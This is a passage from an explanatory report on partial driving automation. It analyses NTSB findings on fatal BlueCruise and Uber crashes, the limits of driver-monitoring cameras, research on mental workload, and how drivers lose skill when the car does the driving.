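- the screen for 1.6 seconds, then the road for 0.4
- the screen for 1 second, then the road for 0.2.

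Neither he nor the car braked or steered before it hit the Honda and killed its driver. He told police he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

The later alert could have given the driver enough time to stop. The Honda was then about 267 metres ahead, and braking hard at 6 m/s² would have taken about 93 metres. That left roughly five seconds to look up, recognise a stopped car and press the pedal, and the average driver in takeover experiments responds in under three. He had little reason to expect a stopped car on a nearly empty motorway, and it is hard to tell at night that a car ahead is stationary. The main clue is how quickly it grows in the driver's view, which he could have noticed only if he kept watching the road.

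According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. The NTSB lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors.

The Philadelphia crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, had more causes. A 23-year-old woman was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. Her car hit the Hyundai without braking, and both other drivers died.

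Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car had told her to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her as looking at the windscreen. However, a still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone, although investigators never got access to hers, and records show no call or text at that moment. They estimate that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL, above Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. A blood test also found traces of cannabis.

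Her speed left her much less time to respond. The road curved, so a driver could see the Hyundai from about 524 feet away at most. To stop within that distance by braking at 6 m/s², a driver must start braking within about 6.3 seconds at 45 mph, but within about 2.3 seconds at 72 mph. Sober people in experiments take longer than 2.3 seconds on average to take over. She may have had even less time, because a car ahead of her swerved round the Hyundai and could have hidden it until then.

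In its probable cause, the NTSB listed alcohol first, its effects possibly made worse by cannabis, followed by distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed speeding and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit the speed as contributing factors. It is hard to say how much overreliance mattered, because a drunk driver holding a phone might well have crashed an ordinary car, and the investigators inferred this driver's state of mind without interviewing her. At the hearing on the two crashes, according to the Associated Press, board members worried that drunk drivers seem to believe such systems can help them drive, in which case overreliance may begin when they decide to get into the car.

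### What the camera counted as attention

Both drivers had a camera pointed at their faces, and Ford's driver monitoring system rated both of them as attentive in the last five seconds.

In San Antonio the reason was the way the system timed its alerts. It issued the first one after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, and any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In principle, a driver could keep alternating 4.9 seconds on the screen with 0.2 seconds on the road, and so look away for 96 per cent of the trip without an alert. The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen were much shorter than that, and each was within the two-second maximum that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recommends for in-car devices. Only the pattern of glances was alarming, because the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds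 (although the look that set off the first alert must have begun before then).

In Philadelphia the problem was the camera's position on the steering column, where it could capture the driver's face but not the space between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen. In November 2024 investigators sat a man in the same model of car at a Ford site, copied the driver's posture from the still image, and asked him to look at a phone resting at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road. The man was three inches taller than the driver, so the match was imperfect, but the test shows that she could have used a phone there without setting off an alert.

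An alert also shows a driver that the car's monitor has rated her as inattentive. If she looks at her phone and hears no alert, she may conclude that it has rated her as attentive enough. A lenient monitor can therefore encourage drivers to rely too much on the car, which is the problem it is meant to prevent.

### What could the drivers have known?

BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to manage the car's speed. Ford designed that cruise control not to slow down, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph, so this was the most relevant fact about the car, but neither driver could have learned it from the manual. Ford's reason for the design was that at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind.

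Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and might still have stopped them. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors registered failed to do so.

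At the hearing, the board's vice chair, Michael Graham, complained that manufacturers tell drivers about these limits only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read in full, the Associated Press reported. But according to the NTSB's final report, even the full manual didn't mention the 65 mph cut-off or specifically describe the limits with stationary vehicles. It did warn that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, and that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system.

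The NTSB nevertheless says that lack of familiarity with the system played no part in either crash. For San Antonio, it notes that the man had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and talked knowledgeably about BlueCruise afterwards. This shows that he knew how to use the system, but not that he knew about the cut-off, and 11,000 miles without a crash would have taught him mainly that the system worked. The evidence for Philadelphia is even weaker, since investigators couldn't determine how well the woman knew BlueCruise, according to the same report.

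Both drivers probably lacked information about the car, but having it might not have saved anyone. If the man in San Antonio had known that his car would not respond to a stopped vehicle at 75 mph, he might have put off reading the map. But he already knew he was supposed to watch the road, and the car had reminded him twice in half a minute. A drunk driver seems even less likely to have acted on a paragraph about cruise control in the manual. A dashboard message whenever the car passed 65 mph would have had a better chance of working than the manual, though how well drivers use such displays is a separate question. No display could have shown either driver an obstacle that the sensors had not detected.

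Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores's CNN report, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That is compatible with the NTSB's account, because the cruise control's failure to slow for stationary cars at that speed was a design choice rather than a defect. The investigators criticised other design choices too. Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, allowed hands-free driving in roadworks, and let drivers set the speed-limiting function up to 20 mph above the limit or leave it off.

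### The test driver in Tempe

Test drivers are professionals whose employers tell them to expect failures, but this did not prevent a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB described the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

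The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between categories that included "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Each time the category changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when it calculated her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. It had identified the danger by 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency response to limit false alarms, so the test driver heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

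The test driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before impact. The investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television programme and that she had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. They named her distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor safety assessment, weak oversight of its test drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings from the in-car camera.

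In this case the car had information that the driver never received. If it had signalled when it first detected something, a driver at about 44 mph would have had roughly four seconds to respond and still stop, which is enough for an average driver. But at that point the software had registered an object and predicted no collision. A car that chimed for every object beside a city road would chime constantly, and the driver would soon stop responding. It would have been more useful to signal that the software kept changing its classification of something ahead, the kind of uncertainty that Chen and colleagues wanted interfaces to show. Removing the one-second delay would have changed little for her, because most people need more than 1.2 seconds to respond.

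However, the alert mattered so much only because she was not watching. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to see Herzberg and react.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

The simple remedy these crashes suggest is to make drivers look at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested how well this works by putting 106 drivers on a test track in cars with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After about half an hour of uneventful driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid.

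Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed into an object they were looking at. Many of them had expected the car to brake or steer, and realised too late that it wouldn't.

That percentage may not reflect how owners behave on public roads. People on a test track may assume the researchers won't let them come to harm, and a rubbish bag may not look worth swerving for. But these drivers had used the automation for only about 30 minutes, and owners have far longer to learn to rely on it.

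The delay is understandable. Like the Level 2 driver at the cones, the driver can't tell in time whether the car will act. It acted every earlier time she waited, so waiting has always been the right choice. If she is told once, before the trip, that the system has limits, she still hasn't been told that this situation is one of them.

### Information, attention or expectation?

The San Antonio crash was mainly a failure of attention. The Honda was visible and the alert came in time, but the driver looked back at his screen. He probably felt free to do so because he didn't expect to have to intervene. Ford said nothing about stationary vehicles, which may have supported that expectation.

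In Philadelphia, alcohol and speed would have made a crash likely whatever the driver knew. The phone also distracted her, and the monitor did not detect this. She lacked the same information about the cruise control as the driver in San Antonio, but it is hard to believe that having it would have changed her behaviour.

In the Tempe crash, the driver stopped paying attention first. The software also left her uninformed, because it had registered an object for more than five seconds before it gave her any sign of danger. An earlier signal might have drawn her attention back to the road, if Uber could have designed one that she would take seriously.

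Only the test-track experiment isolates the effect of what drivers expect the car to do. Those drivers had general information about the system's limits and a clear view of the hazard, but no timely sign that the car was not going to act. This is the strongest case here for operator transparency, but it supports only a display of what the car is about to do about the object ahead. More facts about the system or more reminders to look at the road would not have been enough.

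### What regulators and testers now ask of driver monitoring

Older Level 2 cars measured drivers' attention by the force on the steering wheel, which is a poor indicator. The first fatal crash involving such a system that the NTSB investigated was in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Cameras are better, and the debate is now about what they should count as attention.

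Ford's 2022 system could not meet the criteria for the top ratings from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for safety. The NTSB describes both the system and the criteria.

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP, October 2025 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No running total | Detection after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
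| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Recorded as attention to the road | Detection required |

The bottom row would have mattered in Philadelphia, if a warning could still influence a driver in that condition. The benefit is less certain in San Antonio. None of the man's last three looks at the road would have reset Euro NCAP's count, but depending on what he did earlier, the total might have reached 10 seconds only just before the impact. He had also already received one alert in time, and had looked up and then back down.

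Euro NCAP's and the IIHS's ratings are both voluntary. The IIHS test for these systems, published in March 2024, checks how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-like object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. A good rating guarantees little on its own. Both the IIHS and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

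Binding rules exist outside the United States. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and extends the requirement to all new vehicles from July 2026. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, governs the approval of Level 2 systems (officially "driver control assistance systems"). It requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings if she doesn't respond, and it requires manufacturers to guard against overreliance and not to mislead customers about what the system can do. The first warning may come as late as five seconds after the driver looks away, the same delay as in Ford's 2022 cars. Regulators have been amending the regulation since, partly to allow manoeuvres that the car starts by itself.

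The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB, which can recommend but not regulate, asked for one in 2020, and NHTSA has done research but made no rule. In March 2026 the board replaced that request with a more specific one. It wants NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and repeats its alerts quickly enough to limit how long drivers look away. The board also asked Ford to put such monitoring in its new vehicles and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. These were still recommendations when the report came out. Skores reported that Ford said it would take them "under serious consideration".

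Gaze tracking is also a poor defence against drunk driving, and Ford designed its cameras to detect distraction, not impairment. Congress ordered the government to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology against impaired driving. NHTSA missed that deadline and, according to the latest schedule the NTSB cites, planned to finish analysing public comments on the idea by November 2026.

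Stricter monitoring also has drawbacks. In a study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, drivers using a hands-on Level 2 system received a first warning to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. People get used to warnings that come so often. There is also little evidence that Level 2 systems make driving safer. An IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models found that cars with these systems did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only features such as collision warnings and emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, but manufacturers have not shown that they do.

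Monitoring is still worth improving, because a driver who isn't looking can't use any other information the car gives her. But better monitoring would not have helped the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track, who were already looking at the object. Drivers like them need the car to brake by itself or make it obvious that it won't. A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 partly meets the first need by requiring emergency braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including in the dark, and activates at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that braking of that standard could have cut the impact speed in San Antonio from 74 mph to about 39 mph, even if the driver had never looked up.

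## How does automation change mental workload?

Automation usually makes driving less demanding while it works, but when it can't handle a situation, the driver may suddenly have more to do than she can manage. This matters for transparency because she needs spare attention to use the information the car displays. Even if she has had plenty for an hour, she may have almost none in the few seconds when she most needs that information.

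### How researchers measure workload

Nobody can observe mental workload directly, so researchers ask drivers about it, give them a second task, or record signals from the body.

The usual questionnaire for mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Drivers rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers often average the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Drivers normally fill it in after the drive, so the score can hide a short peak. If a driver's load is 20 for half an hour except for ten seconds at 90, the average over time is 20.4. Drivers don't average their load this exactly, and a fright near the end may affect the whole rating, but the score can't show when the load rose.

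A single workload score also hides changes in opposite directions. In an experiment by de Winter and Stanton, automation generally reduced physical demand and effort, but drivers found automated speed control more frustrating than driving by hand.

Researchers use a second task to estimate mental workload, reasoning that the more of it a driver completes, the more capacity driving leaves her. But if the task is on a screen, the result depends heavily on whether she is free to look away from the road.

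Researchers can record heart rate throughout the drive, but it falls as people get used to a simulator. If everyone drives by hand first, this makes automation look more relaxing than it is. Heart rate can also fall when it would be expected to rise. In one experiment, drivers' average heart rate fell from 73.4 to 71.9 beats per minute when another car cut in dangerously close.

Eye movements are also an ambiguous measure of workload. Drivers under heavy load tend to look around less, but a driver whose gaze wanders could be checking her mirrors or watching a film.

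### How much does automation reduce the load?

The best-known comparison, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), combined 37 studies with 1,049 participants. Adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, while the driver steers. The review's "highly automated driving" category included any system that controlled both speed and steering, so it mixes what would now be Level 2 and Level 3.

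| | Driving by hand | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a display (by hand = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |
| Heart rate in one experiment (beats per minute) | 82.3 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| Time spent using a DVD player in the same experiment | 2.6% | 4.0% | 32.5% |

The top two rows average the results of many studies. The other rows come from a simulator experiment by Carsten and colleagues (2012), in which everyone drove by hand first and used full automation last, so the heart rates are weak evidence.

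Workload ratings were lower with highly automated driving in all 15 studies that compared it with manual driving. Workload drops much more between cruise control and automated steering than between no automation and cruise control. This makes sense because a driver who steers has to look at the road and correct her course at least every three seconds or so. Once the car steers, she can look away for as long as she is willing to risk it.

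That probably also explains most of the jump in display tasks. The advantage disappeared when the second task didn't need the eyes. In one study, drivers judged sentences and recalled words over a hands-free phone, and scored almost the same with and without cruise control. In another, 49 drivers played Twenty Questions no better with highly automated driving than without it. These studies are few and small, so they could have missed a modest effect, but they suggest that automation reduces the visual demands of driving more than the mental ones.

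Later evidence is less favourable to automation. A meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi found that Level 2 automation did not significantly reduce mental workload compared with manual driving (cited in Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*). Vasta and Biondi suggested that the reduction might appear only in drivers experienced with automation, or after long drives. Experience could plausibly matter because it can let people carry out a task at a lower cognitive level or make the traffic seem less complex (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019).

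Another likely reason for the disagreement is the driver's task. A Level 2 driver who supervises properly still has to follow the traffic, which is most of the mental work of driving. The average of 22.7 therefore shouldn't be used to estimate her workload. Nearly all the experiments behind it also took place in simulators, and they lasted only an hour on average.

### What drivers do with the spare attention

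Automation frees some of a driver's attention, and the effect on her situation awareness depends on whether she gives that attention to the road or to something else. De Winter and colleagues found that automation could improve situation awareness when drivers wanted or were told to look for things in their surroundings, but made it worse when they did other tasks.

In one experiment with a real military vehicle, 12 people had to spot objects such as barrels and cones. They detected 47 per cent of them when the vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39 per cent when they drove it themselves. In another study, researchers froze a simulator, blanked its screens and asked drivers about the traffic. The nine drivers with cruise control scored 83 per cent, and the nine without it scored 68 per cent.

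A simulator study found the opposite. Its six drivers, who had tasks that took their eyes off the road, noticed sheep and police cars at the roadside 63 per cent of the time with automation and 77 per cent when driving by hand. Drivers left to themselves may do much worse. When 30 people rode in an automated car on a test track, eight fell asleep, although the researchers had told them that the steering might fail and need correcting.

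The groups in these studies were tiny, and spotting a barrel is far easier than judging the speed of a van, so the results show the direction of the effect better than its size. They still show why a low workload score is poor evidence of readiness. A driver who had scanned the traffic for half an hour could give the same rating as one who had slept.

### From too little to do to too much

Lu describes mental underload while the automation works reliably, and overload when the person suddenly has to solve a problem that the automation has caused. The difference in workload between automated and manual driving seems to grow with the length of the drive. In a simulator study by Saxby and colleagues (2013), automated and manual drivers reported the same workload after 10 minutes. After 50 minutes, the automated drivers reported considerably less, because the manual drivers' workload had risen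 and theirs had not.

Workload peaks because the Level 3 driver has to do in a few seconds what a manual driver spreads over a minute. By the time a manual driver reaches the closed lane, she has probably noticed the van and has some idea of its speed, so she mainly has to add the cones and the officer. The Level 3 driver who looks up from her book has to take in the van, its speed, the cones and the officer all at once.

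People cope with overload partly by skipping steps. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds to avoid a stationary object were less likely to check their mirrors and look over their shoulders than drivers who had seven. They were also more likely to brake instead of steering around the object.

More information can't help a driver whose workload rises too suddenly. In an experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, the automation failed two seconds before a bend and sounded a warning at the same time. None of the five participants kept the car on the road. They had, in effect, all the information they needed but no time to use it.

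### Does attention shrink when there is little to do?

Young and Stanton, in *Malleable attentional resources theory* (2002), proposed that a driver with an easy task may have less attentional capacity in reserve than one with a harder task. On their theory, capacity shrinks to fit the demand, so a sudden problem can overload a driver who would have coped with it if she had been busier beforehand.

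Suppose a driver's full capacity is 100 and a takeover needs 80. If her capacity is fixed, she can manage the takeover however quiet the drive has been, but if a long quiet stretch has shrunk her capacity to 60, she can't. Young and Stanton therefore argue in *Attention and automation* that underload can do at least as much harm as overload, and that reducing a manageable workload isn't necessarily an improvement.

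To test the theory, researchers had people drive a simulator with different amounts of automation while doing a second task on a display. They compared the number of correct answers with the time people spent looking at the task. If mental capacity were fixed, people should have given about as many correct answers per second of looking at every level of automation, but they gave fewer with more automation.

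That measure is clever, but it has an obvious weakness. A driver with automation can take her time answering because she doesn't have to look back at the road as soon as a manual driver does. She would then give fewer answers per second of looking even if her capacity hadn't changed.

Boredom and sleepiness can also explain slow responses. In one experiment in the 2014 review, drivers took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp with automation and 1.06 seconds without it, and many complained of drowsiness. In two other experiments, where drivers had a second task to keep them occupied, they responded faster with automation. This pattern fits the idea that capacity shrinks when demand is low, since the second task raises demand, but it also fits the simpler idea that having something to do keeps people awake.

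Chosen distraction needs no change in capacity either. A driver who is watching a DVD responds late because she is looking at the DVD.

Whether drivers expect a failure may matter most. In a simulator study by Young (2000), 44 people each faced two automation failures without a clear warning, just as the car in front braked. Twenty-seven responded when using cruise control alone and 25 responded when steering was automated too, a smaller drop than the theory predicts. Having already experienced one failure made far more difference than the amount of automation. Only 16 people responded to the first failure they met, but 36 responded to the second.

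Shrinking capacity could still explain part of the problem, but the evidence doesn't require it. It would also matter for takeovers only if capacity took more than a moment to recover. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Shrinking capacity would be a reason to keep drivers moderately busy during the drive, whereas drivers who don't expect a failure need a sign that one is coming.

### Why supervising can be tiring

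Supervising a self-driving car isn't restful, even though it involves little visible activity. The driver has to watch for rare failures and keep judging whether the car has detected what she has seen. She gets no feedback that she is doing this well. Vigilance research cited by de Winter and colleagues finds that such tasks produce workload, stress and frustration. After the test-track rides in which eight people fell asleep, 23 of the 30 participants said they wouldn't want an automated car if they had to supervise it.

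A Level 2 driver can therefore be bored and strained at the same time, and a middling questionnaire score may hide both. She also has a good reason to pick up her phone, because it relieves both.

### Does thinking about something else spoil the takeover?

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tried to separate the effect of mental load from that of the hazard. They asked 38 drivers in a simulator to each take over in six conditions. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed vehicle blocking the left lane. Before the takeover, drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two items earlier.

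The type of hazard affected drivers' responses much more than the mental tasks did. With no other task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first steering or pedal input to deal with the pedestrian, and 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, by about 1.2 m/s² on average. In the pedestrian scene, conversation shortened the manoeuvre by an estimated 0.4 seconds and the memory task lengthened it by 0.05 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant.

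These figures don't show that mental load is harmless. Timing started at the driver's first input, so any delay before that was not measured. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an effect of about two seconds in either direction. Neither task took the driver's eyes off the road, as a book or phone would.

Drivers took longer to get past the pedestrian than the crashed vehicle, but this may not reflect a higher workload. A pedestrian who is still moving may take longer to pass, however calm the driver is. The pedestrian scenes also consistently came earlier, so drivers may have been better prepared for the crashed vehicle. Their workload ratings didn't differ reliably between the two hazards, which suggests that the longer manoeuvre didn't feel like harder work.

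Surprisingly, drivers reported less load when they had a memory task than when they had no other task. The task lowered their ratings of mental demand (from 3.9) and effort (from 3.5) by 1.3 points each, and they thought they had performed better. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring is itself demanding, and that a structured task may give drivers something to focus on. They also mention that drivers may have neglected the memory task and watched the road.

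They also point to signals from the body, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. The number of skin responses, a sign of arousal, fell from about 4.9 to 2.0 with the memory task. But the number per minute hardly changed, so the more likely explanation is that the recordings with the memory task were shorter. Blood oxygen at the front of the brain was lower with conversation in one hazard scene and with the memory task in the other, with no clear pattern.

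The ratings are still a reason to doubt that a driver with nothing else to do is automatically relaxed and ready, but they don't yet justify giving supervising drivers a game to play. In the simulator experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, drivers who felt they had less spare capacity took longer to respond. This suggests the more modest conclusion that spare capacity is what matters.

### Handovers tend to come at difficult moments

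The conditions that automation can't handle are often hard for people too. Roadworks replace the usual lane markings with cones and temporary signs. Dense traffic leaves fewer gaps and gives the driver more vehicles to track. Heavy rain can degrade both the car's sensors and the driver's view. The average workload of manual driving therefore understates the workload of a takeover, because the automation has already dealt with the easy parts, such as empty, straight roads.

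The evidence for an effect on drivers is stronger for traffic than for weather. Körber and colleagues found slower takeovers in dense traffic. Halin and colleagues cite research in which high traffic density significantly increased drivers' workload and stress. Halin and colleagues also cite a study in which fog had no significant effect on takeover performance, so poor visibility may not always make a takeover worse.

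Drivers can reduce the peak in workload by taking control before they have to. Halin and colleagues had 29 people drive the same simulated route six times, once with and once without mental arithmetic at each of three levels of traffic complexity. Participants could freely switch adaptive cruise control on and off. They used it for less of the time in complex conditions, which included heavier traffic and roadworks, but the arithmetic had no significant effect on how much they used it. Drivers therefore seem to adjust their use of automation more readily to a difficult road than to their own distraction.

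This wasn't a takeover experiment, and its cruise control had an odd design. The brake pedal didn't work while the system was on, and drivers had to switch it off with a button, so anyone might avoid using it in heavy traffic. But Kircher and colleagues (2014), whose simulator study is in the earlier review, found something similar with 29 drivers. They tended to resume control when the automation was likely to reach its limits and to leave it on when it could handle the situation. To do that, drivers need some knowledge of those limits, which a transparent car could provide.

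### What information costs

A car that keeps its driver informed throughout the trip might lower the peak in workload at a takeover, because the driver would have less to find out, but following the information takes continual attention. A one-second glance at a display every 20 seconds adds up to three minutes an hour, and the driver may go a month without a takeover.

The price depends on where the attention comes from. A Level 3 driver gives up three minutes of her book. A Level 2 driver gives up three minutes of watching the road, which is the job she is there to do. (A remote assistant who switches between cars may have to pay a similar price for each one.)

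The effect of a display on workload also depends on when the supervisor looks at it. On a quiet motorway she has attention to spare, and a little more to do might even help her stay alert. In roadworks she has much less attention to spare, but a display that shows everything the software has detected will be at its fullest because there is more to detect.

A car that has advance data on roadworks could avoid some of this by delaying the alert until about a minute before it reaches them. It can't do that for a lane that a crew closed that morning, so the driver has to learn about the closure when workload is at its peak.

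## Do people lose driving skill when the car drives?

A driver who takes over from the car at roadworks may face her hardest few seconds of driving that month, with less recent practice than someone who steers every day. There is little evidence on drivers, but experience in aviation suggests that people lose the thinking skills sooner than the manual control skills.

### The hardest work with the least practice

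In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how operators of automated industrial plants lose skill. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and the operator gets the rest, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to find the fault. Both fade without use, and the operator uses neither while the automation works. Operators usually have to step in only when something unusual has happened, so they have the least practice when the task is hardest.

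Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who is out of practice loses her sense of how much to correct and when, so she performs like a beginner again. She also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction. Similarly, a driver who takes over and feels the car sway can't easily tell whether a fault or her own steering is causing it.

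The problem gets worse as automation improves, because an operator whose system fails only once a year gets almost no practice. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might therefore need the most investment in training.

The argument is weaker for today's cars because most owners still drive part of each trip by hand. UN rules limit Level 3 lane keeping to motorway-like roads, so its users still steer through towns. But they get less practice driving on motorways, where the car will prompt them to take over.

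### Which skills does a driver stop using?

It helps to divide driving skill into vehicle handling, hazard perception and judgement, because automation doesn't affect them equally.

| Skill | At the closed lane | Level 2 driver | Level 3 driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle handling | Braking and steering smoothly into the gap | Unused | Unused |
| Hazard perception | Spotting the cones and expecting the van to draw level | In use if she watches the road | Unused while she reads |
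| Judgement | Deciding to merge behind the van instead of stopping | In use if she keeps asking herself what she would do | Unused while she reads |

The best clues to how fast each skill fades come from flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Flying rules reflect this difference. Pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

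By analogy, a driver should keep her handling skill for many months, with some loss of smoothness, but her judgement should fade sooner. It is harder to predict how long hazard perception will last, because it is partly a habit of looking and partly knowledge of what traffic tends to do. The analogy may be too pessimistic for a Level 2 driver, who still has the road in front of her, because Mengelkoch's pilots stopped flying altogether.

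### The first minutes back at the wheel

A driver can steer badly after twenty minutes of automation without having lost any skill, because her steering is still adjusted to the conditions in which she last drove.

Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested on a track how drivers steer when they take back control from the car. According to Kubota's (2016) report for Stanford University's news service, 22 drivers steered through a 15-second course with a lane change, then let go while the car drove itself back to the start. After four rounds, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that the same turn of the wheel turned the car much more sharply. This imitated the more sensitive steering of a car at higher speed. The drivers knew about the change and could try out the steering on the straight,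 but they still steered quite differently from before. When the researchers restored the original ratio, the drivers at first turned the wheel too little. Nobody missed the lane change. Russell and colleagues found no such adjustment period after they changed the steering torque, which affects how heavy the wheel feels.

A change of speed can have an effect similar to the experiment's large change of steering ratio. In a simple model of cornering, the sideways acceleration from a given turn of the wheel grows with the square of the speed. A driver who last steered at 40 km/h and takes over at 110 km/h would get about 7.6 times as much, close to the experiment's 7.5-fold increase in steering sensitivity. Real cars usually respond less sharply than this model at high speed. An experienced driver can also see how fast she is going and has driven at that speed before, so the experiment probably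 overstates the trouble she would have.

These drivers knew about the steering change in advance, but that didn't correct their steering. Ilana Nisky, one of the researchers, explained to Kubota that a person can know about a change while their motor control still has to learn it through experience. A few seconds of steering therefore prepares a driver better than a message that the steering will feel sharper.

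This brief effect is easily confused with a loss of skill over years. *Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills*, a review by the Center for Automotive Research, reports that drivers who resume control after a period of automation perform worse than drivers who have been driving all along. It says only that prolonged use "may cause a loss of skills". Lu cites a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which the side effects of automation, such as poor performance after a failure, grew with the degree of automation. This is probably also a short-term effect, since people are unlikely to lose a well-learned skill during a laboratory session.

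### What happened to airline pilots

The most informative evidence on long-term loss comes from an experiment in which Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off. Only two also practised without the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which control inputs to make. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

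The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival at the airport, without autopilot or flight director, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and were more than 300 feet off their altitude on 5 of 48. With full automation, they never strayed off course and were off their altitude once, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The pilots had more trouble when they mixed manual and automatic control. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with less automation. Casner and colleagues thought this busy phase overwhelmed the pilots' skills more easily. But after seeing missed speeds and altitudes on arrival, the researchers had also suspected a problem with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it,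 when the autopilot was off. If the same problem explains the missed speeds during the climb, the pilots needed to know more about what the automation was doing, and a better display might have helped.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all of them had tuned the radio beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they had failed to keep checking where they were and what came next.

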